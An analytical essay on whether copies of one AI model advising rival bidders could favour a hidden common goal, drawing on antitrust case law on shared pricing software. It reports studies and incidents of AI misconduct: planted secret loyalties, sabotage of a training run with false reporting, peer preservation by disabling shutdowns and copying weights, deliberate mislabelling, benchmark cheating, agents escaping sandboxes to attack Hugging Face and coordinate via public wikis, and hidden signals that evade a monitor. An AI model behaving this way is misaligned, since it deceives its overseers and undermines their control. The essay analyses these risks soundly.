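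*AI Integrity* (2026) sets out who might tamper with a model and how. A state could break into a vendor's network, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier. An employee acting alone already has access to the training systems and data. A terrorist group, with less money and skill, would be more likely to poison public datasets that vendors collect. The paper also lists a misaligned AI that already pursues unintended goals and has the same access as an employee.

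A broad loyalty would be much harder to build than a narrow one. A narrow loyalty might make the model recommend the supplier's steel whenever a certain phrase appeared in the tender documents. With a broad one, the model would look for chances to help the supplier in every conversation and choose its own methods. The coordinated double agent in the steel example needs something close to a broad loyalty, because it has to work out that A's refusal makes a win for B useful to the supplier.

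So far, researchers have built narrow secret loyalties into models. In 2026, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to take actions that favored a chosen beneficiary under specific conditions. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, such loyalties can already evade audits that have no access to a model's internals. Researchers don't yet know whether current methods could produce a broad loyalty. The position paper's research agenda includes building more of these models to study them and test defenses.

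The forum post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that someone who plants a secret loyalty in one model will probably plant it in others too, and that these models would all be allies. If so, A might switch vendors and get another adviser with the same loyalty. The post also explains why planting a loyalty would be difficult. An attacker has to get past the vendor's controls and may leave traces in logs and training data. The attacker must also make the model adopt exactly the intended goal, and vendors face a version of the same problem when they try to align a model themselves.

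*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts that several states will have covert access inside the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. So far, researchers have examined only loyalties that they or their colleagues planted.

### The vendor's own interests

The position paper's example from a deployed model concerns a different kind of loyalty. In July 2025, it emerged that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI acknowledged the behavior, said it was unintended, and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it.

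The views Grok looked up were Musk's, not the user's, which is one feature a common goal needs. Two opposing campaigns that asked it about the same policy might both have received answers closer to his position. But looking up an owner's opinion falls far short of steering two clients toward a result that benefits him. The discussion following Joe Kwon's post *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* likewise distinguishes subtly favoring someone from reasoning strategically on that person's behalf.

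Whether a model would favor one bidder for its vendor's commercial benefit is conjecture. Both A and B pay the vendor, which usually gains nothing from either one winning. It would gain if the winner then bought more AI, so the goal of giving the contract to the firm that uses more AI could come from the vendor's interests. A vendor that deliberately trained a model to have this goal would risk losing both customers if they found out, but a model could also acquire it by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that loyalty to its maker is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and that human writing contains many examples of loyalty to learn from.

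*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that found nearly the opposite behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 was working in a simulated Anthropic team that was about to publish a safety claim for a new Claude model, and it found an older test that contradicted the claim. After managers told the assistant to drop the matter and released the model, the assistant tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, the assistant gave a hesitant employee the evidence, told her how to get the information out, and drafted a question for her to post to researchers at other companies.

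An assistant that put its vendor's sales first would have kept quiet. This was a single transcript, though, and direct leaks were rare when Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. Opus 4.7 leaked in three runs, six other models leaked in one run each, and the rest, including Opus 4.5, never did. The scenario also made the vendor look dishonest, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would nudge a client toward buying a bit more AI.

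### A preference for other AI systems

There is better evidence that models lean toward AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first when it did.

That might be good advice, so Trabelsi and colleagues also compared the models' salary estimates with American government wage records. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs in the matched records paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for comparable jobs. If A and B both asked whether to automate their site planning, both instances might therefore be too enthusiastic. The study did not test rival clients,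 so it doesn't show whether a model would help the keener firm win.

Models sometimes go much further when another AI might be shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports experiments by researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz on seven models. Each model worked for a fictional company and had to assess another AI or manage the server that stored its weights. If the model did its job properly, the company would shut the other AI down. The prompts did not ask the models to prevent this, but all seven did so at significant rates, using methods such as inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying weights to other servers. The researchers call this behavior peer preservation.

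Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the other AI. Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to openly refuse tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical.

Peer preservation could become a common goal in a tender if the result decided whether an AI kept running. Suppose B will shut down its planning AI if it loses, while A will keep its own either way. An instance that tries to prevent shutdowns would favor B whichever firm it was advising. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments did not test a situation like this. The models in those experiments protected trusted collaborators most strongly, and A's and B's advisers have never worked together. But all seven models gave some protection even to AIs with which they had a bad history.

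In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, other researchers repeated some of the experiments with five of the models. They confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size, and their results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. They then tested four models with a human employee, who would be fired for a low score, in place of the AI under review. The models protected the human about as much as the AI.

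That makes peer preservation a weaker basis for a common goal. If a model is reluctant to harm any colleague, A's adviser would also have a reason to protect A's estimators, whose jobs might depend on A winning. Two such advisers could each defend the people and systems on their own side.

### Goals that arise by accident in training

Lynch and colleagues also studied models that worked against their instructions for what appeared to be ethical reasons. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping a fictional research team remove certain internal representations from another model during training. Gemini had objected that this would stop the other model from withdrawing its consent, but the project lead had overruled it. In the clearest transcript, Gemini planted a file that made the training run remove nothing, then reported that the run had gone normally. It admitted this only when the project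 lead asked directly.

Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid an intervention, in one of its 20 runs. Several others intervened often but told the team.

Another experiment comes closer to a common goal because separate instances of a model pushed toward the same result. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other instances to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always non-compliant. In one version, they told the instances that transcripts labeled non-compliant would be used to train future models out of such behavior. In another, they told them this about transcripts labeled compliant.

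Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when the correct label would discourage refusals, but in 3% when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 86% and 17%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. Each call was separate, so the instances needed no contact to favor the same outcome.

Other vendors' models gave the wrong labels much less often, at most 14% of the time when the correct label would discourage refusals. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance because Claude models often treat those subjects as morally important. Other subjects might affect other models more. A stricter definition of compliance in the instructions reduced Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 86% to 7%, mainly because the model declined to give a label instead of giving a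 wrong one.

These instances were all working for one organization, so they weren't betraying rival clients. Lynch and colleagues describe a more worrying combination, in which a research agent sabotages a training run and a second AI declines to report it because it shares the first agent's objection. They observed the two failures only separately.

### From a tendency to a rigged contest

A double agent would be useful to the steel supplier only if it reliably favored the supplier, whichever client it was advising. The lean toward AI in Trabelsi and colleagues' experiments is fairly consistent, appearing in every model and in several kinds of task. The more dramatic behavior is inconsistent. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a startup founder asked GPT-5.5 to help hide from investors a payment to himself. It altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In at least one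 other run, with the same weights and the same basic facts, it instead warned the investors from his own laptop.

The test conditions may also have encouraged some of this behavior. Kahn describes a Google DeepMind study that found models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts no longer included language stressing the importance of achieving their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language. That addresses the concern about wording, but her team also lists role-playing and imitation of training data as possible explanations. A story about a trusted colleague facing shutdown could prompt a model to act out a rescue in a way that a spreadsheet of steel prices probably wouldn't.

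Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behavior, so their rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said the sabotage scenario might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The suspicion therefore doesn't clearly explain the sabotage, but there were too few runs to rule that out.

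Even a stable preference may not affect a model's work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices that seven models made between outcomes in areas such as policy and animals. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices, but the paper argues that such preferences fail to become incentives. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that how persistently models work on a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. A model that preferred one bidder might therefore try harder for that client without giving the other a false figure.

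A small difference in mark-up could decide a close tender. If A's adviser recommended a mark-up of 13% instead of 10%, A would bid $45.2 million and lose to B's $45.1 million. But if B's adviser had the same tendency to overprice, B would bid $46.3 million and A would still win.

A shared mistake can also favor one firm without any hidden goal. Suppose the model overrates AI, and B's adviser wrongly expects automated site planning to save $1.5 million. The adviser estimates B's costs at $39.5 million, adds 10% and recommends a bid of $43.45 million, which beats A's $44 million. The firm that uses more AI wins, as it does when both instances are pursuing that result, but here each adviser was trying to win for its own client.

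After learning about B's plans, an adviser that merely overrates AI would still tell A to bid $44 million, but one trying to get the contract to the firm that uses more AI would have a reason to tell A to bid more.

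## How instances on opposite sides could be linked

An adviser that wants the contract to go to the firm using more AI has to learn, or correctly guess, something about the other firm. It could read stored records that both sides can reach, or exchange messages with the other firm's adviser in a place where both can write. It could also work out what a copy of itself would do when advising the other firm, without receiving any information from that side. A's managers would have to look for each link in a different place and break it in a different way.

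### Stored information that both sides can reach

Persistent memory is the simplest route. If A's instance saves a note of A's lowest acceptable price in a store that B's instance can also read, B's instance gets the exact figure the next time it opens the store. The note is a trace, and a well-kept system also logs which account read it. Keeping separate stores removes this link, and a decoy figure planted in A's files can show whether information still reaches B's instance.

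A shared store can spread information quickly even if no agent sends it to another. *Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the file went into a library that every agent could read. After about an hour, the agents had proved 37 statements. Then one agent found a way to get a false proof accepted. Over the next 27 minutes, the trick spread through the library and the agents "proved" the other 34.

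These agents were competing for credit, since a solved problem disappeared from the pool. Nine percent used the trick outright, and another 5% did so after hesitating. A further 24% refused, and many of them complained to the organizers or to other agents. The remaining 62% never noticed it. So a shared store links only the instances that read it, and copies of one model can respond differently to what they find there. If A's price turned up in a common store, B's instance might use it, ignore it or warn B's managers that it shouldn't be there.

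A vendor can also pool many clients' records and use the pool to advise each client, as some pricing software does. B gets a benchmark instead of A's figures, but a benchmark drawn from very few firms reveals a lot about each one. If the pool contains only A and B and shows an average cost of $40.5 million, B can double that and subtract its own $41 million to get A's exact cost, $40 million. With ten firms in the pool, the same method gives only the combined costs of the other nine. The information is as current as the vendor's last update. The vendor's database should show whose records were included, and a contract that keeps A's records out of the pool removes this link.

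Retraining is a slower and less precise link. If the vendor trains its next model on both firms' conversations, the model mostly passes on tendencies, such as expecting low mark-ups on a certain kind of work, although models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Cao and Hu put the usual gap between updates at 6 to 12 months, so A's prices from last year could reach B this way, but its price for a tender due next week couldn't arrive in time. Evidence of this link is in the vendor's training records, which neither client normally sees. A can prevent it by choosing a product whose terms rule out training on its text.

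### The OpenAI agents' message board

Messages are faster than retraining and can carry anything an instance can write down. The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which ExploitGym's developers did not intend. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from them.

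METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

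METR classed roughly 37,000 of the messages as information or ideas and 19,000 as questions or requests. Many of the messages were about ways to cheat. Agents also shared more than 5,000 files, results of experiments, and login credentials that one of them had found exposed on the internet. Some agents assigned work to others and set rules for who could veto a step.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Within four hours they had a cheat that would work on any of the tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team. On July 11, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working copy of the method, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about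 20% to over 90% within hours.

The agents therefore had a link and a common goal that OpenAI had not set, which was to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. But they did not have opposing clients. Every agent worked for OpenAI on the same kind of test, and one agent's success did not harm the others. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the behavior, but METR did not look into that.

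One part of the incident resembles an adviser deliberately losing its client's bid. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs in order to learn how the scoring worked, and other agents recruited them and pressed them to keep their promises. One agent tried to delay for two hours and noted that it was reluctant to give up its remaining budget. It then decided to go ahead because the result would be valuable to many others, but METR did not confirm that it followed through.

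But most of these agents had little to lose. The recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets, and many volunteers already expected to fail. Self-interest also explains much of the attack on Hugging Face. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, which mattered to their own results, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. A's adviser would have to give up a contract that A could easily win in order to help the copy advising a competitor, and the incident doesn't show whether it would.

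The agents in the attack didn't need identical weights to be linked. About 95% ran an internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and both kinds used the same board. If A's and B's instances could write to a shared place, moving B to another model would not close that channel.

Agents also used the board to pass on earlier work. About ten hours after it opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but a much larger budget. The older agent gave it its notes and research in progress. The new agent skipped a check that the older one had already made, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In the same way, a note from A's instance could give B's instance an unfinished plan as well as a price.

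Anyone who can write to an open board can pretend to be someone else, which would matter to rivals. After some confusion over identities, agents began signing messages cryptographically on July 13, and at least 19 published keys. Even then, METR found one agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature. B's instance would face the same difficulty with a note written in the name of A's adviser, because a third bidder could have left it to mislead them both.

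### How the messages came to light

An earlier round of messages came to light after the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems on July 4, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the system two days later, erasing the messages. It restarted its experiments on July 7, and by the next day new agents were leaving messages again. Clearing stored messages therefore breaks the link between agents only until agents start leaving new ones.

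On July 13 Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems. The investigators later worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). That was far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR warns that those agents made errors and may have given too charitable an account. Messages of this kind leave plenty of evidence, but A's managers would need access to it and a lot of help reading it.

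Other OpenAI agents left their messages on the public web, which is closer to A and B's position because instances working for different clients could both reach a public page. Reuters reported in September that two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent activity. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks. Fortune (2026) puts the period at roughly two months.

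The agents had a web-lookup task. According to Clark, they asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI seems to have known well before the public did, since the researchers say activity plummeted a day after the company found out. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

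On the day the story broke, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, mentioned hints that many other wikis might be affected. By September 9, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites, and a day later Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who were still finding new ones. Again, nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents were working for rival clients.

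If A's and B's instances both had web access, A's could pass a price to B's through a wiki page in minutes, well within the week before the deadline. This would leave an outgoing request in A's logs and an edit in the page's history, but somebody would have to check them to discover the exchange. The wiki messages date from mid-June, and the researchers found them in late August. After a delay that long, the buyer would already have opened both bids and signed the contract.

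OpenAI's agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it, so A's managers also couldn't safely rely on a read-only setting to cut the link. They would do better to keep the price from any instance with web access.

### Guessing what a copy will do

Some messages on the ExploitGym board were so terse that a newcomer should have struggled to understand them, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents also had the same ideas independently. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had begun leaving messages elsewhere five hours earlier. Two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes separately, also about five hours apart.

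It is hard to say how much of this came from the shared model, because the agents were also stuck on the same kind of problem in the same surroundings. Even the agent that started the main board misjudged the cause. It concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, when its own message had prompted them.

If copies think this much alike, one could coordinate with another without communicating. A's instance might reason that it would add 10% to costs if it were advising B, and conclude that B's adviser will do the same. This involves no delay, and the only direct trace would be in whatever reasoning the instance wrote down. Firewalls and separate accounts don't help, because no message passes between the two sides. To prevent this kind of coordination, A has to make the guess unreliable, most simply by using a different model from B's.

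A's and B's instances are linked if, for example, A's chooses 15% because it expects B's to choose 10%. Matching advice that comes only from shared training is not a link.

Lee's opening prices suggest that some models will make such guesses much better than others. A copy of the small Gemini model could have predicted the other copies' price to the cent from its own usual opening price, while a copy of the small GPT model would often have been far off.

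Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested how well isolated copies of the same model understand each other without an agreed code. One instance, the sender, sees two words, learns which is the target, and writes a description of each. Another instance, the receiver, sees the words and descriptions and has to name the target. The two instances share no memory, and neither gets any hint about how to signal.

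Shirnin and Kudelya ran this with seven models on 300 word pairs. They played each pair twice, with a different word as the target each time, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver that always chose the first word would therefore score zero, and one that guessed at random would score 25%.

Five of the seven models scored above 90% when there were no restrictions and the sender could simply write which word was the target. In the harder version, the sender had to avoid any signal that an uninformed reader would notice. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, served as that reader, and every description it flagged counted as a failure.

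| Model | No restrictions | Hidden signals only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 64.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.00% | 4.67% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The restriction hardly lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, while most of the other models did far worse under it. Scores can fall below 25% because flagged or unfinished answers count as failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro in particular often reached its text limit while still working out how to hide the signal.

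Shirnin and Kudelya chose GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to stand in for a casual reader. They admit that some of the signals it let through might reasonably count as explicit. A suspicious auditor would probably catch more, so Gemini's 91.67% overstates what it could hide from one.

Shirnin and Kudelya also paired different models, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Success with hidden signals averaged 62% over the six pairings, ranging from 40% when gpt-oss read Qwen's descriptions to 83% when Gemini read those of gpt-oss. Copies of the same model scored 100%, but only because the test used 30 word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies. The experiment therefore can't show how large the advantage of a shared model is. It does suggest that using a different vendor would weaken this kind of link without reliably breaking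 it, since every mixed pairing beat chance.

Signals that a copy reads easily can also mislead it. In another test on the same 30 pairs, Shirnin and Kudelya told the sender to steer the receiver toward the wrong word, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden signals did so every time. The receiver had no way to tell a helpful copy from a hostile one. If B's adviser trusted what it read in A's text, an adviser loyal to A could use that trust to mislead it.

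All of these results measure ability, not inclination. Both instances knew they were playing a game, the sender had instructions to signal, and the receiver had instructions to look for the target. Shirnin and Kudelya say the results are not evidence that models behave this way in ordinary use. Nobody would tell A's and B's advisers to cooperate, and their clients would have opposing interests.

### Recognizing one's own model

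A guess about a copy is useful only if the other side is using one. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) could tell which family of models wrote a text. Each model read solutions to math and coding problems, summaries, dialogue, and answers about politics and values, then chose a family from a list or said that it couldn't tell.

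Choi and colleagues conclude that models are best at identifying their own family. They measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications. On math, news summaries and politics, the GPT, Claude and Llama models scored between 0.33 and 0.37 on their own families. The DeepSeek and Mistral models scored between 0.13 and 0.21, and the DeepSeek models were better at identifying GPT than their own family.

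Those scores may not reflect recognition at all. A model that always answered with the name of its own family would label all of that family's texts correctly and all other texts incorrectly. If all nine models supplied the same number of texts, its F1 score would be 0.36 when its family had two models in the test and 0.20 when it had one. GPT, Claude and Llama had two each and Mistral had one, and their scores are close to these. Always giving the same answer would also explain why many models were over 90% accurate on their own family's texts despite such low F1 scores.

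The models did better with familiar models, identifying 33.8% of texts by those released before their own training data ended but only 14.9% of texts by those released later. An adviser might therefore fail to recognize a copy of itself, since a model is usually released after its training data ends. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

A's instance may not need this skill, though. If A's manager asks it whether B can see her price now that both firms use the same model, she has told it which model is advising B, the one fact that a guess depends on. Choi and colleagues found that models do use such information. When they told a model which other model would read its explanations of math problems, weaker readers' accuracy rose by up to 10%, although that task was also cooperative.

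### When a guess would be enough

In the steel supplier example, suppose each instance follows a single rule. It recommends the usual 10% mark-up if its client accepts the supplier's steel and 15% if its client refuses. A's costs are $40 million and B's are $41 million, as before.

| A's decision on the steel | B's decision on the steel | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Does the supplier get the order? |
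|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | $44m | $45.1m | A | Yes |
| Accepts | Refuses | $44m | $47.15m | A | Yes |
| Refuses | Accepts | $46m | $45.1m | B | Yes |
| Refuses | Refuses | $46m | $47.15m | A | No |

The supplier gets the order whenever at least one firm accepts its steel, even though neither instance has learned anything about the other firm. If both instances had added 10%, A would have won every time, and the supplier would have lost the order in the third row. The rule works in that row only because B's instance sticks to 10%. If it had also added 15%, A would have won at $46 million. A's instance can't see B's advice, but it can reasonably expect a copy with the same goal to add the usual 10% when its client accepts the steel.

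An instance would produce the same bids if it overpriced for every client who refused the steel, without considering its copy. This would be unlinked disloyalty, and A's managers could not distinguish it from a successful guess about the copy by looking at one tender.

When A's instance guesses, it can predict how a copy reasons but not what is in the copy's context, such as B's costs. If those were $43 million, B would bid $47.3 million and A would win at $46 million despite the inflated mark-up. To be sure of losing to a rival with those costs, A's instance would have to recommend more than 18.25%, and managers used to 10% would probably ask why. If the stored figure or the message gave it B's actual bid of $45.1 million, it could recommend 13% and lose by $100,000, and managers would be less likely to question that mark-up.

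A very short message could supply the information that a guess lacks. Whether B has accepted the steel is a single yes or no, which is as much as the receiver had to recover in each round of Shirnin and Kudelya's game. A bid between $44.0 million and $47.1 million, to the nearest $0.1 million, has 32 possible values, so conveying it takes five yes-or-no answers. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were independent, its score of 91.67% for two rounds in a row would mean about 96% for one round and 80% for five. But B's instance would need to write something that A's instance reads before the deadline. The bid itself can't carry the message because it is sealed, but a question to the buyer could if the buyer circulates bidders' questions to everyone.

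Such a message would also change what A's managers could find in their own files. An instance that has to guess B's decision must raise the mark-up every time A refuses the steel, even when B has refused it too. An instance that knows B's decision can leave the mark-up at 10% when both have refused and raise it only when B has accepted.

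## How courts separate a common vendor from a conspiracy

If A and B kept submitting similar, high bids on one model's advice, the public buyer might take them to court. American judges have already heard similar cases, in which competing hotels used the same pricing software, room prices rose, and guests sued the hotels and the vendor for price-fixing. Two federal appeals courts have ruled on claims about one vendor, Cendyn, and reached opposite results. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, in an opinion by Judge Bea (2025). The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) revived a case about Atlantic City casino-hotels.

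Neither court decided what the software did. Both cases were at an early stage, where judges assume the facts in the complaint are true and ask whether they plausibly describe a violation. If they do, the case can move to discovery, in which the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and testimony.

### Hub, spokes and rim

Both groups of guests sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. A violation requires an agreement. A firm that raises its prices on its own doesn't break this law, even if it does so after seeing a competitor raise theirs. So two human managers who arrived at high prices the way Fish and colleagues' simulated agents did probably wouldn't have violated Section 1.

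Lawyers compare a conspiracy that runs through a common supplier or adviser to a wheel. The supplier or adviser is the hub, the competitors that deal with it are the spokes, and an agreement among those competitors is the rim. If A and B each buy the same AI adviser, the wheel has a hub and two spokes. If their managers also agree to bid whatever the adviser recommends, that agreement is the rim.

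The rim matters because courts treat a price-fixing agreement between competitors as illegal in itself, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that it harmed the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, a longer analysis that weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

Competitors who fix prices rarely leave a written agreement, so plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence. They usually begin with parallel conduct, such as several firms raising prices at about the same time. That isn't enough, because firms facing the same costs and customers may make the same decision independently. The plaintiffs also need what courts call plus factors, which make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit names three kinds but says there can be others:

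- a motive to join a price-fixing conspiracy
- acts against the firm's own interests
- signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors giving each other assurances

An act is against a firm's interests here if it would be irrational in a competitive market. Suppose A raises its mark-up from 10% to 20% and bids $48 million. If B stays at 10%, B wins with a bid of $45.1 million. A's increase makes sense only if A expects B to raise its price too, and an agreement would explain that expectation.

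But tacit coordination would also explain it if A had watched B's bids in earlier tenders. The Third Circuit acknowledges that motive and acts against self-interest can be weak evidence of conspiracy in markets with few sellers, because they may only reflect how a small group of competitors normally behaves.

### The Las Vegas hotels

The Las Vegas guests said the hotels adopted the software over about ten years. Caesars began in late 2004, Wynn in 2008, Treasure Island by around 2010, and two others by 2014. The main program took in a hotel's own prices and occupancy and recommended room rates at least once a day. A related tool collected competitors' public prices. The guests also cited Cendyn's marketing claim that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

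The plaintiffs did not claim that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. They initially claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, but the trial judge found too little evidence of an agreement, and the plaintiffs dropped this claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that the hotels' separate licenses, taken together, had raised prices.

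Bea rejected this argument. Each license required the hotel to pay and Cendyn to provide software, but the hotel could still set its own prices and buy other companies' products. He compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, whose suggestions may affect a hotel's profits but are not part of the supply chain for its rooms. He also imagined several hotels hiring the same market research firm. If they all learned that guests like to sleep late, they might all start charging for a late check-out, but they would still have as much reason to compete for those guests.

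According to Bea, a hotel also doesn't join a conspiracy merely by adopting software that it knows its competitors use. In Jo and colleagues' model, B might choose A's vendor because it expects to profit if both firms make the same mistakes. On Bea's reasoning, that choice alone would not show an agreement with A.

In a footnote to the ruling, Bea says the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. In another, he leaves open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices, which could matter to a company that lets an AI agent set prices without approval. He also warns that the freedom to reject a recommendation would not protect competitors who had agreed to follow it. In a 1960 case, his court upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a shared price list. The dealers had agreed to use the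 list as a starting point, although none had to charge the listed prices.

The American Antitrust Institute, which filed briefs supporting the guests, argues that the judges confused an agreement with its effects. In its view, all agreements restrain trade to some extent, so the judges should have asked whether these licenses harmed competition. The guests had alleged that prices rose and occupancy fell. The institute also objects that the ruling exempts a whole class of contracts from the rule of reason.

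The Ninth Circuit still would not rehear the guests' case, Mealey's reported in December 2025 in *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing Petition*. The Supreme Court declined to review it on April 20, 2026 (Arcieri, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). That refusal ends the case but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agrees with the ruling.

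### The Atlantic City hotels

The Atlantic City guests, by contrast, alleged that each casino-hotel continuously sent its current, non-public prices and occupancy to Cendyn's software, which analyzed them along with the same data from the hotel's competitors and recommended new room rates several times a day. They also alleged that every hotel knew its competitors were contributing data on the same terms.

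These hotels, too, allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations. Employees needed special permission to override one, and Cendyn told hotels to do so only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances". Cendyn also scored each hotel on how often it overrode the software.

As evidence of parallel conduct, the guests pointed to hotels charging more while filling fewer rooms. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. But at Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, prices showed no clear trend and occupancy mostly rose.

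The guests offered all three kinds of plus factor. They cited the hotels' years of financial trouble after the 2008 recession as a motive. As signs of a traditional conspiracy, they cited the exchange of data through the software, meetings at industry events and a sudden change in how the hotels set prices. A former Cendyn executive had also publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

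The argument about self-interest depended on how casino-hotels make money. In 2017, gambling brought in about 72% of the Atlantic City industry's revenue and rooms only 11%, so a hotel with empty rooms could also lose gambling revenue. This gave a casino-hotel with falling occupancy an unusually strong reason to cut its rates. The Third Circuit found that keeping rates high made sense only if each hotel knew the others would not undercut it, and said it could think of no explanation other than collusion.

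That seems too strong. By 2019 gambling's share of revenue had fallen to about 55% and rooms' share had risen to about 19%. Collusion could have caused this shift, but so could each hotel's own decision to rely less on cheap rooms. The Las Vegas guests also complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill rooms and started charging more for them. Bea replied that it is not anticompetitive for a firm to try to maximize its profit.

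The trial judge dismissed the Atlantic City case because the hotels adopted the software over fourteen years, kept the final say on prices, and were not alleged to have pooled their data. The Third Circuit disagreed on every point. It held that the adoption dates mattered little, because the alleged conspiracy was to use the software together from 2018 onward, by which time all the hotels had it. Competitors can also fix prices by agreement even if they sometimes depart from the agreed price.

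Unlike the trial judge, the appeals judges thought the guests' complaint plausibly described an exchange of confidential information through the software. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the program worked, but the guests could hardly provide that without access to Cendyn's internal records.

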